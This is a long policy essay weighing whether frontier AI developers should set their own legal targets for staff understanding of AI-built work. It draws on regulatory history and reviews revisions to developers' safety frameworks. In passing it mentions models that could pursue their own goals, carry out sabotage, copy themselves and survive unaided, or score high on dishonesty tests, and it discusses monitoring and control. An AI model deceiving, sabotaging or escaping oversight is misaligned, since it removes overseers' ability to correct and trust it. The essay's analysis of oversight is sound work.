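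This argument is also harder to apply to human understanding, because the developer's knowledge of its own work is what is in doubt. A drug company's chemists understood their drugs, but a developer whose staff have stopped reading the code may know little more about it than a capable outsider with the same access. The developer would still know which systems matter most, which have failed before and whom to ask about them, so it is well placed to decide where a target is needed. But people who have lost track of their work are poorly placed to notice how much they no longer understand, which is a reason to have someone else do the testing.

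### Rules specific enough to enforce

A legal duty to maintain "adequate understanding" would be as hard to enforce as the duty to publish "true and fair" accounts. Braithwaite expected rules written for a single firm to produce more convictions because they would be simpler and more clearly worded. A code that has to cover every firm grows complicated, and company lawyers exploit the complications. In his model, the compliance group's reports would also show prosecutors which recommendations managers had defied and which insiders to subpoena.

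Rules for one firm can also avoid conflicts that block general ones. Australian health officials wanted meat-packing plants to wash their floors often for hygiene, while safety officials wanted the floors dry because workers carried knives. The agencies could not agree, which helped neither consumers nor workers. Braithwaite would have let each slaughterhouse propose its own washing rule after consulting its employees. AI developers face a similar conflict. Good security means letting as few people as possible see sensitive code, but shared understanding requires several people to know each system well. A developer could propose a compromise that suits its own teams, and the regulator would not have to find one for the whole industry.

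This argument applies well to AI developers. If a developer promised that two named engineers could explain, without AI help, how each training run scores the model's answers, an examiner could test that promise in an afternoon, and a court could understand the result. But a developer could also write a precise rule that is very easy to meet. Braithwaite conceded that there was "no satisfactory answer" to the worry that companies would draft their rules to evade the spirit of the law. He suspected that simple rules written by firms would be no easier to evade than complicated ones written by governments, and said that only empirical research could settle this.

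### Rules that can keep up

AI developers change their methods every few months, faster than legislatures can change laws. Coglianese and Crum argue that fixed rules work only when regulators deal with a fairly stable class of products whose problems have well-understood causes. AI doesn't fit that description, because its uses range from cancer screening to social media, developers keep reconfiguring and retraining their models, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have catalogued more than a thousand risks. A fixed rule can easily fail to achieve its purpose. If the law forbids developers to use race as a variable, for example, a model may still learn to discriminate from postcodes, and the ban may make it harder for developers to detect this.

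A fixed rule about human understanding could go wrong in a similar way. For example, a law that made staff read a set share of their agents' written reasoning would achieve less as models solved more problems without writing their reasoning down. A developer that had set its own target could replace it with a better one within weeks.

The variety of AI is a weaker reason for self-set targets than the speed of change. Coglianese and Crum write about AI across the whole economy, where a rule for medical software makes no sense for a chatbot. A human-understanding target would apply to perhaps a dozen companies, all training large models with the help of coding agents. They organise their teams differently, but one definition of understanding might suit them all. Coglianese and Crum also accept fixed rules where good practice is obvious. For example, they suggest that the law might require a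 chatbot to offer a crisis hotline to someone who asks how to harm themselves.

Braithwaite also argued that rules would improve faster if firms wrote their own. When researchers discover a new industrial carcinogen, a government can spend years redrafting a general rule to meet objections from different industries, and firms wait for the final version before investing. If the law required every firm to write a stricter rule immediately, most would soon be following theirs while the agency argued with the few whose drafts were too weak. The agency could also let one firm replace an outdated test with a better one without every other firm demanding to drop the test too.

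The same flexibility lets a company lower its target quickly. American state laws already allow developers to change their frameworks first and explain afterwards. A law on human understanding could avoid this by letting developers raise their targets immediately but requiring approval to lower them.

### Starting with principles

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) treat the choice between flexible and fixed requirements partly as a matter of timing. Specific rules give companies certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. They recommend that governments start mainly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently build regulators' expertise. They think the requirements should probably become more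 specific over time, some sooner than others.

A self-set target could avoid both the vague standards that Braithwaite distrusted because nobody could enforce them and the detailed rules that Schuett and colleagues distrust when they come too early. The law would state the principle, for instance that the people responsible for a frontier model must understand how it was built. Each developer would turn this into a rule precise enough to enforce. After a few years the regulator could compare the results and make the best rules compulsory for everyone, so the developers' freedom would be a temporary way of finding out what works.

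Schuett and colleagues state the assumptions behind their advice and say that a more rule-heavy approach might be preferable if these are contested. Two of the assumptions clearly hold for human understanding of AI development. The risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, and the relevant safety practices are new, since no frontier developer has yet tried a comprehension audit. Their assumption that developers are best placed to invent better practices is more doubtful, because no frontier developer publishes a measure of its staff's understanding and the most detailed test so far comes from a research paper.

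Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest, so they want close oversight from the beginning. The American state laws have adopted the rest of their advice but much less of this oversight. Adding a duty to set a target for understanding would leave the same gap if nobody examined how developers interpret it.

### Whether staff accept rules they helped to write

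People may take a rule more seriously if they helped write it. An Australian drug executive told Braithwaite that if the company fudged its research results, it was up to the Health Department to find out: "It's not our responsibility. That's their job." An American executive admitted that when colleagues could not agree on whether a drug was safe, they sometimes sent it to the government to decide. Braithwaite thought that companies would find it harder to avoid responsibility for rules they had written. He cited a review by the psychologist Victor Vroom, which found that people generally accept decisions more readily, and carry them out better, when they have helped make them.

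American mining offers some support. The 1977 mine safety law let an operator replace a federal standard with its own alternative if it protected miners at least as well. By 1982 the government had approved about 600 such requests. Officials told Braithwaite that they rarely had to cite a company for breaking a rule it had asked for, which they attributed to the companies' commitment. Few citations could also mean that inspectors seldom looked.

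The argument applies to human understanding only if the right people write the target. Vroom's evidence is about people who take part in a decision, but a developer's lawyers could draft the whole document without consulting a single engineer. The engineers would then face examinations designed by another department. A production manager in Guatemala said "I think of them as a pain in the ass" when Braithwaite asked whether inspectors from the company's headquarters felt like part of the same team.

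Another problem with approval, which Braithwaite acknowledged, is that a company would feel less committed to its rules if the agency had rejected its first draft and insisted on something stricter. Approval therefore protects the public from a weak target but also reduces one of the benefits of letting the company write it.

How the regulator treats honest mistakes would also matter. In 1979 the drug company SmithKline discovered contaminants in two of its nasal sprays, recalled 1.2 million bottles and treated the employee who found the problem as something of a hero. According to company executives, the government then put out a press release implying that the government had found the contamination and forced the recall. A developer that reports a gap in its own understanding will be less inclined to look for the next one if the regulator announces the gap as a scandal.

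### Compulsory planning in other industries

So far the case rests on theory, interviews and a few old figures, but laws that fourteen American states passed in the 1990s come fairly close to testing it. They required factories to plan how to reduce toxic pollution and to file public progress reports, but let each factory choose its own goals and methods.

The economist Lori Snyder Bennear evaluated these laws in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, using records from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. The study compared plants in states with planning laws to plants elsewhere, allowing for differences between the plants, the states and the other rules they faced. Plants under planning laws reduced their toxic releases by 30 percent more than other plants did and were more likely to cut pollution at its source, according to *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*,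 Stavins and Miller's final report on the research project that included the study. This is the best evidence that a firm may change its behaviour when the law makes it set goals, even if the law doesn't say what the goals should be. The figure does not show whether the plants kept improving after their first few plans.

The data are also in some doubt because plants reported their own releases to a federal register, and had to report a chemical only if they used more than a certain amount. A plant that released 500 pounds each of two chemicals one year might report 495 pounds of the first and nothing for the second the next year, because its use of the second had fallen just below the threshold. The register would show a fall from 1,000 pounds to 495, although the true total could still be 995. Stavins and Miller report that up to 40 percent of the apparent decline in Massachusetts may have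 arisen this way. The threshold applied in every state, so it need not explain the gap that Bennear found, unless the planning laws gave plants an extra reason to get below it. A developer that had to test its staff only on "important" systems could similarly avoid some tests by deciding that fewer of its systems were important.

*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* (Bui 2011) found a smaller effect from a broader set of state programmes. These offered technical help, education, grants and awards, and in some states charged fees or penalized plants that failed to report. Bui followed 7,157 plants from 1988 to 2003. Average releases fell by about 12 percent after a state adopted a programme, but the fall was 24 percent in states that acted early and 5 percent in those that acted late. These programmes differed from compulsory planning, so the result neither confirms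 nor contradicts Bennear's.

The most useful finding for AI law is that technical help and education reduced releases the most, while penalties for failing to report had little effect except for substances that regulators could easily monitor. Bui suggests that the penalties failed because regulators could not check whether the plants' figures were accurate. A fine for missing an understanding target might fail for the same reason if the developer does its own testing.

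Food safety provides evidence from a field where the government measures harm directly. In 2001 the US Food and Drug Administration required juice producers to write contamination-control plans, known as Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) plans. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, used federal records of foodborne illness from 1998 to 2008 to compare the change in illnesses from juice with the change in a comparison group. They estimated that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year, and judged that its benefits compared favourably with its costs.

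It is less clear that the planning deserves the credit. The Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, a critical account by someone who attended an FDA meeting on the rule, points out that only apple and orange juice had been causing problems and concludes, "The solution was not HACCP, it was pasteurization." If that is right, the government could have prevented the same illnesses by telling producers to heat their juice. The criticism counts for less in AI, because nobody yet knows of a remedy for the loss of human understanding that is as simple as pasteurization. But self-set plans are a second-best choice once a regulator knows what works.

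The record in meat and poultry is more mixed. The US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service attributed about a third of the fall in the share of samples testing positive for *Salmonella* to process regulations, including HACCP, and two-thirds to actions that managers chose for themselves. The effect of regulation varied widely, however. In about a quarter of plants, it accounted for at least half of the control over contamination, and in some, all of it. A legal duty may similarly do far more for a developer that has never thought about its staff's understanding than for one that already tests it.

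But cleaner samples did not bring a lasting fall in illness. The trade publication WATTAgNet's *Why food safety inspection of poultry is on the wrong track* (2013) noted that human salmonellosis in the United States had not changed in the fifteen years since HACCP began, even though raw products carried much less *Salmonella*. People also catch *Salmonella* from other foods, and illnesses from chicken seem to have fallen in the rule's first few years before progress stopped. Even so, contamination, which plants and inspectors could easily track, fell far more than the illness they wanted to prevent. Developers might likewise pass more comprehension audits every year without getting better at catching dangerous mistakes.

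Reviews of this research are cautious. Bennear and Coglianese concluded in *Flexible Environmental Regulation* that many flexible approaches "can sometimes work, to some degree", and questioned whether the gains were large enough to justify using them more. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, thought such strategies deserved more attention but were unlikely to be reliable enough to become the mainstay of environmental protection. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, from a 2018 report on high-hazard industries such as offshore drilling, found a lack of systematic research on which types of regulation work and under what conditions. Coglianese and Crum, who favour compulsory planning for AI, warn that without audits, firms may produce plans only for show.

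### The missing outside count

These studies were possible because researchers had something to count. Federal health officials record illnesses independently of what juice producers claim, and a pound of a toxic chemical is the same in every state. There is no comparable count of human understanding, so a legislature could require every developer to set a target and still be unable to tell, ten years later, whether anyone understood more than before.

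Supporters of self-set targets can answer that this difficulty is one reason to use them. Stavins and Miller describe a theoretical model in which planning duties are most useful when reductions in risk are hard to measure but effort is easy to measure, provided that the effort reduces risk. That condition is plausible for pollution, since a factory that studies its processes often finds that it is wasting materials it has paid for. It is less certain that effort improves understanding. A team that spends a day a week explaining its systems to one another might come to know them thoroughly, or it might learn little because nobody reads the slides it produces.

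The model also implies that if cutting pollution is expensive for a plant, writing a plan will not by itself make the plant cut more. A developer in the same position would make the easy improvements, such as having whoever directed an experiment write up what happened, but would be much less likely to delay a training run until its staff had caught up. A self-set target could change that only if missing it carried a penalty, such as a ban on releasing the AI model.

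The National Academies suggest that regulators and firms track near misses and other warning signs in industries where disasters are too rare to show whether a rule is working. These signs may not predict disasters well enough to justify penalties, but they can help a regulator see whether its rules are having any effect. An AI developer might count incidents that nobody on its staff could explain, defects that reviewers missed, failed comprehension audits, and sabotage that the company planted as a test and its reviewers overlooked. Hardly any of this information exists today, but developers would start to produce it if they had to set and test targets.

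Self-set targets would be useful only if outsiders could compare companies. Stavins and Miller think that the public progress reports helped reduce pollution partly because they let people compare factories in the same industry. The factories chose their own goals, but federal law had already set the measure by listing the chemicals and requiring plants to report how much of each they released. The pollution laws are therefore a good precedent for letting developers decide how much understanding to aim for, but not for letting them decide what counts as understanding.

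## The case that self-set targets would entrench developer control

No government has defined human understanding of AI-built work, so a law requiring developers to set their own targets would probably also let them decide what understanding means. Critics can argue that this would be worse than having no law. At present, a developer has no official answer when someone claims that its staff understand too little of what AI has built. Under such a law, it could answer that it had met its legally required target. The definition that suited the company would have become the legal meaning of "enough", and critics would have to argue against the statute as well as the company.

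### The limits Braithwaite would not let firms negotiate

Braithwaite wanted companies to write their own rules, but he expected many to slip provisions past the agency without officials seeing what those provisions implied. A company's lawyers would go over the draft far more closely than any government employee. He conceded that there was "no satisfactory answer" to this, but added that businesses find ways around every system of control, including rules that governments write. Businesses also influence those rules. Joseph Stetler, a former president of the American drug manufacturers' association, recalled that it had commented on 60 proposed regulations in three or four years. He said that at least a third never appeared in final form, and that regulators took up a significant part of the association's suggestions every time. In practice, if governments wrote the rules instead, companies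 might still edit them heavily.

Another weakness of rules for a single firm is that fewer outsiders pay attention to them. Braithwaite thought an environmental group would be more likely to fight a lax national limit on effluent than a permit for one factory. Local people sometimes make up for this. At some American coal mines, miners protested against plans for the roofs they had to work under, and forced the federal agency to reverse its approval. A target for human understanding has no such defenders. The public would bear much of the danger but cannot see the work. The engineers can see it, but many of them might prefer an easy standard because they would have to sit the examinations.

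Braithwaite wanted the coal dust limit to be "national and nonnegotiable", with insurers and epidemiologists helping to decide it alongside mine owners and miners. He thought company-specific rules would be safe enough in many other areas if standards from a national debate tightly constrained them. Someone who fears that self-set targets would entrench developers can accept both points and still argue that the minimum level of human understanding should be set in the same way as the coal dust limit.

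Braithwaite also considered the objection that his model would give corporations the power of a government without the checks on it. He dismissed it because companies already made rules and punished employees under them, and his model would let an elected government veto those rules. The American AI laws contain no such veto. If a legislature added self-set targets to them without adding a veto, it would give developers the power to write rules without the democratic control that Braithwaite's model included.

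### How a company's procedures become the law

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to American civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but gave employers little detail about how to comply. Employers wanted to show that they were complying, so they created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and internal grievance procedures.

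*The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger, 1999) traces how grievance procedures came to count in employers' favor in court. Personnel specialists recommended them as protection against lawsuits before the courts had given employers much reason to believe they would help. As more employers adopted the procedures, they came to look like something any fair employer would have, and judges began to give employers credit for them.

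In 1998 the Supreme Court made such procedures part of a legal defence. An employer facing certain claims of harassment by a supervisor could avoid liability by showing that it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the help it offered, such as a complaints procedure. The following year the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission advised employers to have an anti-harassment policy and a complaints procedure. Employers had chosen these procedures to demonstrate compliance, and within a few decades courts and regulators were treating them as a large part of compliance itself. Edelman called this process "legal endogeneity", because the law's meaning comes partly from the organisations it regulates.

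Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the theory in *When Organizations Rule*, using a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They recorded whether judges mentioned an employer's procedures, treated them as relevant, or deferred to them, which meant accepting that a procedure's existence was evidence of compliance without asking whether it worked. Deference increased significantly over the period and was most likely when plaintiffs had little clout and when the legal theory required judges to rule on something about the organisation that they could not observe.

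Staff understanding is hard to observe in the same way. A judge would see a written target, a schedule of audits and a pass rate, and would have to decide whether the engineers knew what their agents had built. An employment case has a claimant who can describe what happened, but a case about understanding might have no such claimant because nobody had yet been harmed.

The study does not prove that employers who won their cases had discriminated, and some of their measures did work. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, followed 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Making particular people responsible for diversity led to the broadest increases in the share of women and Black people in management, while diversity training and evaluations of managers did the least. This is encouraging for a target that names who must be able to explain each system. But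 a judge who checks only whether a procedure exists will give effective and ineffective procedures the same credit.

Waldman (2020) found the same process in privacy law. *Privacy Law's False Promise* draws on interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and executives at firms that sell compliance software. Waldman argues that training sessions, audits and paper trails had become a substitute for actually protecting people's data.

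Facebook is an example of how this can fail. A 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required the company to run a privacy programme and hire an outside assessor to examine it every two years. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers reported that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively in the two years to February 2017. During those years Facebook had learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained data on its users, up to 87 million of them by Facebook's later estimate. The assessor was independent, but it examined controls that Facebook had designed. The commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 despite the favourable assessments, but the assessments had not warned the public before journalists exposed the problem.

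American regulators have sometimes deliberately accepted a procedure in place of a standard. Braithwaite describes how the Federal Communications Commission dealt with pop songs that promoted illegal drugs. It required each broadcaster to have a responsible employee review questionable records before playing them, rather than defining an unacceptable lyric. An AI developer could similarly set itself the target of having a responsible employee review every training run. Inspectors could easily confirm that the reviews took place, but neither they nor the company would have to decide what the employee needed to understand.

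### A softer rubric

A developer could weaken a target even if it let outsiders do all the testing. Suppose independent auditors examine 17 randomly chosen pieces of the developer's work each quarter, and a strict grading rubric would fail 25 percent of all its work. The chance that at least one of the 17 fails is 1 − 0.75¹⁷, or about 99 percent.

Now suppose the developer writes the rubric. It keeps the questions about the overall design and how the team tested the software, but drops those about what happens in unusual cases. Only 5 percent of the same work would fail this rubric, so the chance that the auditors find a failure drops to 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or about 58 percent. In roughly two quarters out of five, they would report a clean record for a company whose staff, by the stricter standard, do not understand a quarter of their work. If the developer softened the rubric until only 1 percent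 failed, the chance would be about 16 percent.

In this example nobody has cheated, the sample is random and the staff know exactly as much as before. Yet a developer that switched from the strict rubric to the soft one could report that its pass rate had risen from 75 to 95 percent. More audits would only partly help. With 90 a quarter, the auditors would again be almost certain to find a failure, but four-fifths of the gaps that the strict rubric would catch would still count as passes, however many audits there were.

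The fictional team that fails in Bodkin and colleagues' illustration would probably pass this softer rubric, since its leader was wrong only about what happened to runs that stopped early. Bodkin and colleagues say that the required level of comprehension should be the same whoever conducts the audits, but that would be hard to guarantee if developers set the thresholds in their own safety frameworks.

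Even their published proposal sets no fixed standard for understanding the inner workings of models. Contributors need not exceed the understanding of deep learning that "prevails in the industry". This keeps the standard achievable, but a few companies employ many of the researchers and decide how much to spend on their work. If those companies all cut back, understanding could stagnate and every company would still meet the standard. Research progress would raise the standard only after the knowledge had spread through the industry.

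### What happened when banks measured their own risk

The closest natural experiment comes from banking. Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Under Basel II, the international rules regulators agreed in 2004, a large bank could use its own models, if its supervisor approved them, to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. A formula written by regulators turned each estimate into a capital requirement. A lower estimate meant less capital, and banks generally regard capital as expensive. Banks without approved models used a standardised approach, in which regulators set the risk weights.

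Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) studied the German version of this reform in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. German banks began using their own models in 2007 and moved their loans over in stages, which let the researchers compare loans under the two approaches. Banks systematically under-reported risk, and those that stood to gain more from it under-reported more. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers found that actual default rates exceeded the banks' estimates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, so a bank that predicted 150 defaults among 10,000 loans would have seen 200 to 250.

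Loans whose capital requirements were set using the banks' own models had lower requirements than other loans but defaulted more often. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier and told their regulators otherwise. Similarly, engineers at an AI developer could know that nobody understands a system while the developer's compliance report records a pass.

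*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) found a similar pattern in the United States. It looked at syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to the same borrower. The banks should have produced similar risk estimates, since they were judging the same loan, but banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. Across a portfolio, the difference in the estimated chance of default could be as large as 1 percentage point, enough to improve the capital ratio of a typical loan portfolio by as much as 33 percent. The estimates from banks with little capital were also worse at explaining the interest rates on the loans, so they seem to have been less informative as well as more optimistic.

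Manipulation did not account for all the differences between banks. In a 2013 review of credit risk, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international rules, attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights to real differences in their lending, and the rest to differences in the practices of banks and their supervisors.

The committee still decided in 2017 to limit the models. It set a floor on a bank's total risk-weighted assets at 72.5 percent of what the standardised approach would give. If that approach gives €100 billion, the bank must count at least €72.5 billion, even if its own models give a lower figure. At a minimum capital requirement of 8 percent, it would need at least €5.8 billion of capital, compared with €8 billion under the standardised approach. The committee also barred banks from using the most flexible kind of model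 for loans to large companies and other banks, and from using any of their own credit risk models for shareholdings. Banks kept some freedom to estimate their own risks, but within limits that did not depend on their estimates.

These banks had much less freedom than a developer would have under a self-set target. Regulators had defined default, written the formula and approved the models, so the banks only did the measuring. Loan defaults also eventually become visible, which is how researchers discovered the bias. A developer that chose the definition and the level, as well as doing the measuring, could hide a weak standard more easily, and no later event would reliably expose it.

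The comparison may be unfair to developers in one respect. A bank gains from every low estimate, whereas a developer gains from a soft target only if a strict one would hurt it. But a target needs a penalty to be effective, and the penalty gives the developer a reason to soften the target. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, describes this effect inside an AI company in a passage that Gallagher quotes. He recalls "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could have forced a slowdown. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result.

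### What developers write when the choice is theirs

Safety frameworks are already self-set standards, and in the most detailed study of their contents, Stelling and colleagues, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, gave them an overall median score of only 18 percent. They gave written reasons for 780 separate scores. A company that copied the best commitment on every criterion would score 74 percent on protecting models from theft but only 40 percent on safeguards against misuse. They suggest that security teams could borrow established protocols from ordinary cybersecurity, while nothing equally precise existed for the safe release of AI models.

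The median company scored 6 percent on measures against losing control of a model, where companies had even less established practice to draw on. Most of what they described was research they hoped to do. Human understanding of AI-built work also lacks an established protocol, so a legislature that left it to developers should expect a score closer to 6 percent than to 74.

Few companies had arranged for anyone to challenge their judgment. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. OpenAI scored well for its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews evidence and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leaders can make decisions without the group.

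SaferAI scored companies' documents, and a company may do more than it writes down. SaferAI also chose the criteria and had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 percent. However, the scores could also have been too generous, because companies earned credit for stating a threshold clearly even if they had set it too high to catch anything.

### How developers have revised their frameworks

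Between 2025 and 2026, several leading developers rewrote important commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The table compares these and other changes. Its wording for Google DeepMind and xAI comes from Stelling and colleagues, who tracked the two companies' revisions.

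| Developer | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels" | Carries out its own plans whatever others do, but "cannot commit" to following its industry-wide recommendations alone | If one developer paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace |
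| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard excluded attacks by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders | Anthropic called it a minor revision |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a model only if its risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower | Release a highly capable model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Simpler and clearer capability levels |
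| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Threshold for AI research: "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | No clear reason |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The safety case "will be updated" through testing and new threat models | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" | No clear reason |
| xAI, August 2025 | Outside experts test the company's safeguards | The company "may" show outside experts unredacted versions of its publications | No clear reason |

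The change at Anthropic matters most because its earlier promise was the strongest. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe the old policy as including a commitment to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accuses the company of abandoning many commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. Karnofsky defends the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but accepts that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One commenter replied that employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

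Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. For instance, its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial left the question open, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the planned safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic added that it could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. This is to its credit, but it also confirms that the company could have done so and that only its own judgment prevented it.

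Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research, the one most relevant to human understanding, around the time it was finding the threshold harder to apply. On February 10, 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a formal case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals.

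Two weeks later, the new policy replaced the threshold, which had covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The new threshold would apply when a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not the productivity of researchers, and said that the clarification did not significantly change the substance. But the threshold is harder to cross on this reading than on one based on productivity, because researchers could become twice as productive while a shortage of computing power kept progress from doubling.

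The rewrite did more than relax the policy. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 even though it had decided that its policy did not require one. The new policy also includes a separate threshold for models that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage, which a model might reach well before it doubled the pace of research.

The other developers explained less. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 included specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and in August it published a final framework without the specific thresholds. xAI did set a limit of 50 percent on dishonesty. It released a coding model that far exceeded this limit, then another model that scored 49 percent. The limit may have led xAI to improve its models, or the company may have just worked to pass the test.

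Some frameworks now also let a developer lower its standards in response to its rivals. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind's framework lets it justify releasing a model on the grounds that the model adds little to the risk competitors already pose. If two companies each measure themselves against the other, both standards can fall without either company breaking its rules. A target for human understanding could include the same kind of clause, and a developer whose staff had stopped reading code could then justify this by showing that its competitors' staff had also stopped.

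One of Anthropic's existing safety goals gives some idea of what a self-set target might look like. The company plans to reach an "eyes on everything" state for its internal AI development, with central records of all critical activities, but it plans to use AI to analyse those records. This could be a very good safeguard, and it may catch more than tired employees would. It also suggests how easily a developer could respond to a legal requirement for human understanding by substituting something it sincerely believes is better.

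### Telling learning from loosening

Developers reply that a framework has to change because the technology does. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, its models were essentially chat programs, but they now run code and carry out long tasks by themselves. The company has always called the policy a living document. Anthropic lists five versions that took effect between February and July 2026, and it publishes marked-up copies showing the changes in recent ones. An early threshold can also be wrong. In 2024 Anthropic decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help, at the level it had first considered, did not call for the stricter safeguards it had attached to that level.

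A company may also behave better than its rules require. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on November 30, 2026, nine months after giving up its commitment to pause, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This is good evidence that the company didn't drop the commitment in order to race ahead. But the company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong, and a self-set target would depend heavily on their willingness.

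Stelling and colleagues point out that, without a record of what changed and why, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has adapted its commitments or weakened them. They praise Anthropic for explaining its rewrite at length. But a company can give a sincere and detailed reason for loosening its rules, so it helps to ask whether the reason is about measuring danger or about competition. Anthropic's finding that its biological tests could not settle the question is about measuring danger. Its concern that rivals would overtake it during a pause may also be correct, but it is about the competitive disadvantage of keeping the promise, and would apply even if the threshold were in exactly the right place.

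A company often finds out what is wrong with a rule only when it has to apply it, so the timing of a change is weaker evidence of self-interest than it looks. Anthropic, for example, narrowed its security standard in the same month that it first activated the safeguards the standard belonged to. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It said that the shorter deadline had led to rushed work. That is plausible, but a company that simply wanted fewer deadlines would say the same.

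Google DeepMind's removal of a number from its threshold is stronger evidence. If the company had learned that doubling the pace of research was the wrong threshold, it could have replaced "2x" with another figure. Instead, it removed the figure, which made the threshold harder to test, and recorded no lesson about where the threshold should be. The same would be true if a developer promised that two engineers could explain each training run, then changed this to a promise of "appropriate" understanding.

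A company that is learning should also sometimes find that its rules were too weak. Anthropic has tightened some of its procedures. It now publishes regular risk reports, and in April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its board, the power to approve its choice of outside reviewers. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks in the same revision that made other commitments vaguer. These changes are improvements, but they don't make up for a weaker threshold elsewhere.

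Anthropic has also promised to try not to make its safety goals less ambitious simply because it cannot meet them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of goals that the company has completed or changed. One goal was to build an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards that did at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding such weaknesses. The company reported reaching this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Readers can see what success meant because the goal included a benchmark. They can learn much less from another goal, to launch ambitious research projects on security, because the company could meet it by launching the projects.

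Auditors could check more directly whether a developer has loosened its target for human understanding. Bodkin and colleagues want companies to keep the minutes or recordings of every comprehension audit. Whenever a developer proposed a new rubric, auditors could use it to regrade the previous year's meetings from those records. If 25 percent had failed under the old rubric and only 5 percent failed under the new one, the new rubric would be softer, whatever the company's reasons. The developer could still defend the change, for example by showing that the dropped questions tested people's memory of trivial details and that wrong answers to them had never coincided with serious defects. But it would have to make that case with the lower failure rate already known, before the new rubric was used to report better results.

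## The case for giving the standard to someone else

A developer may know more than anyone else about its own training code and still be a poor judge of whether it knows enough. Some people therefore want developers to supply records, explanations and advice, but want someone else to define understanding and test for it. They disagree about who that should be, and the main candidates are a public agency, an industry body under government supervision, private regulators licensed by the government, and auditors who work inside the company.

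### Separating risk management from ownership

AI laws mostly leave the management of a model's risks to the company that owns it, because the company has the expertise. Writing about labour, human rights and environmental standards in 2009, the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued that a standard-setter also needs independence, representativeness and operational capacity. Firms usually have the expertise and the capacity. But they lack independence, which matters most for monitoring, and they represent few people beyond those with an economic stake in them. Abbott and Snidal thought this would be a problem even if a firm sincerely wanted to regulate itself.

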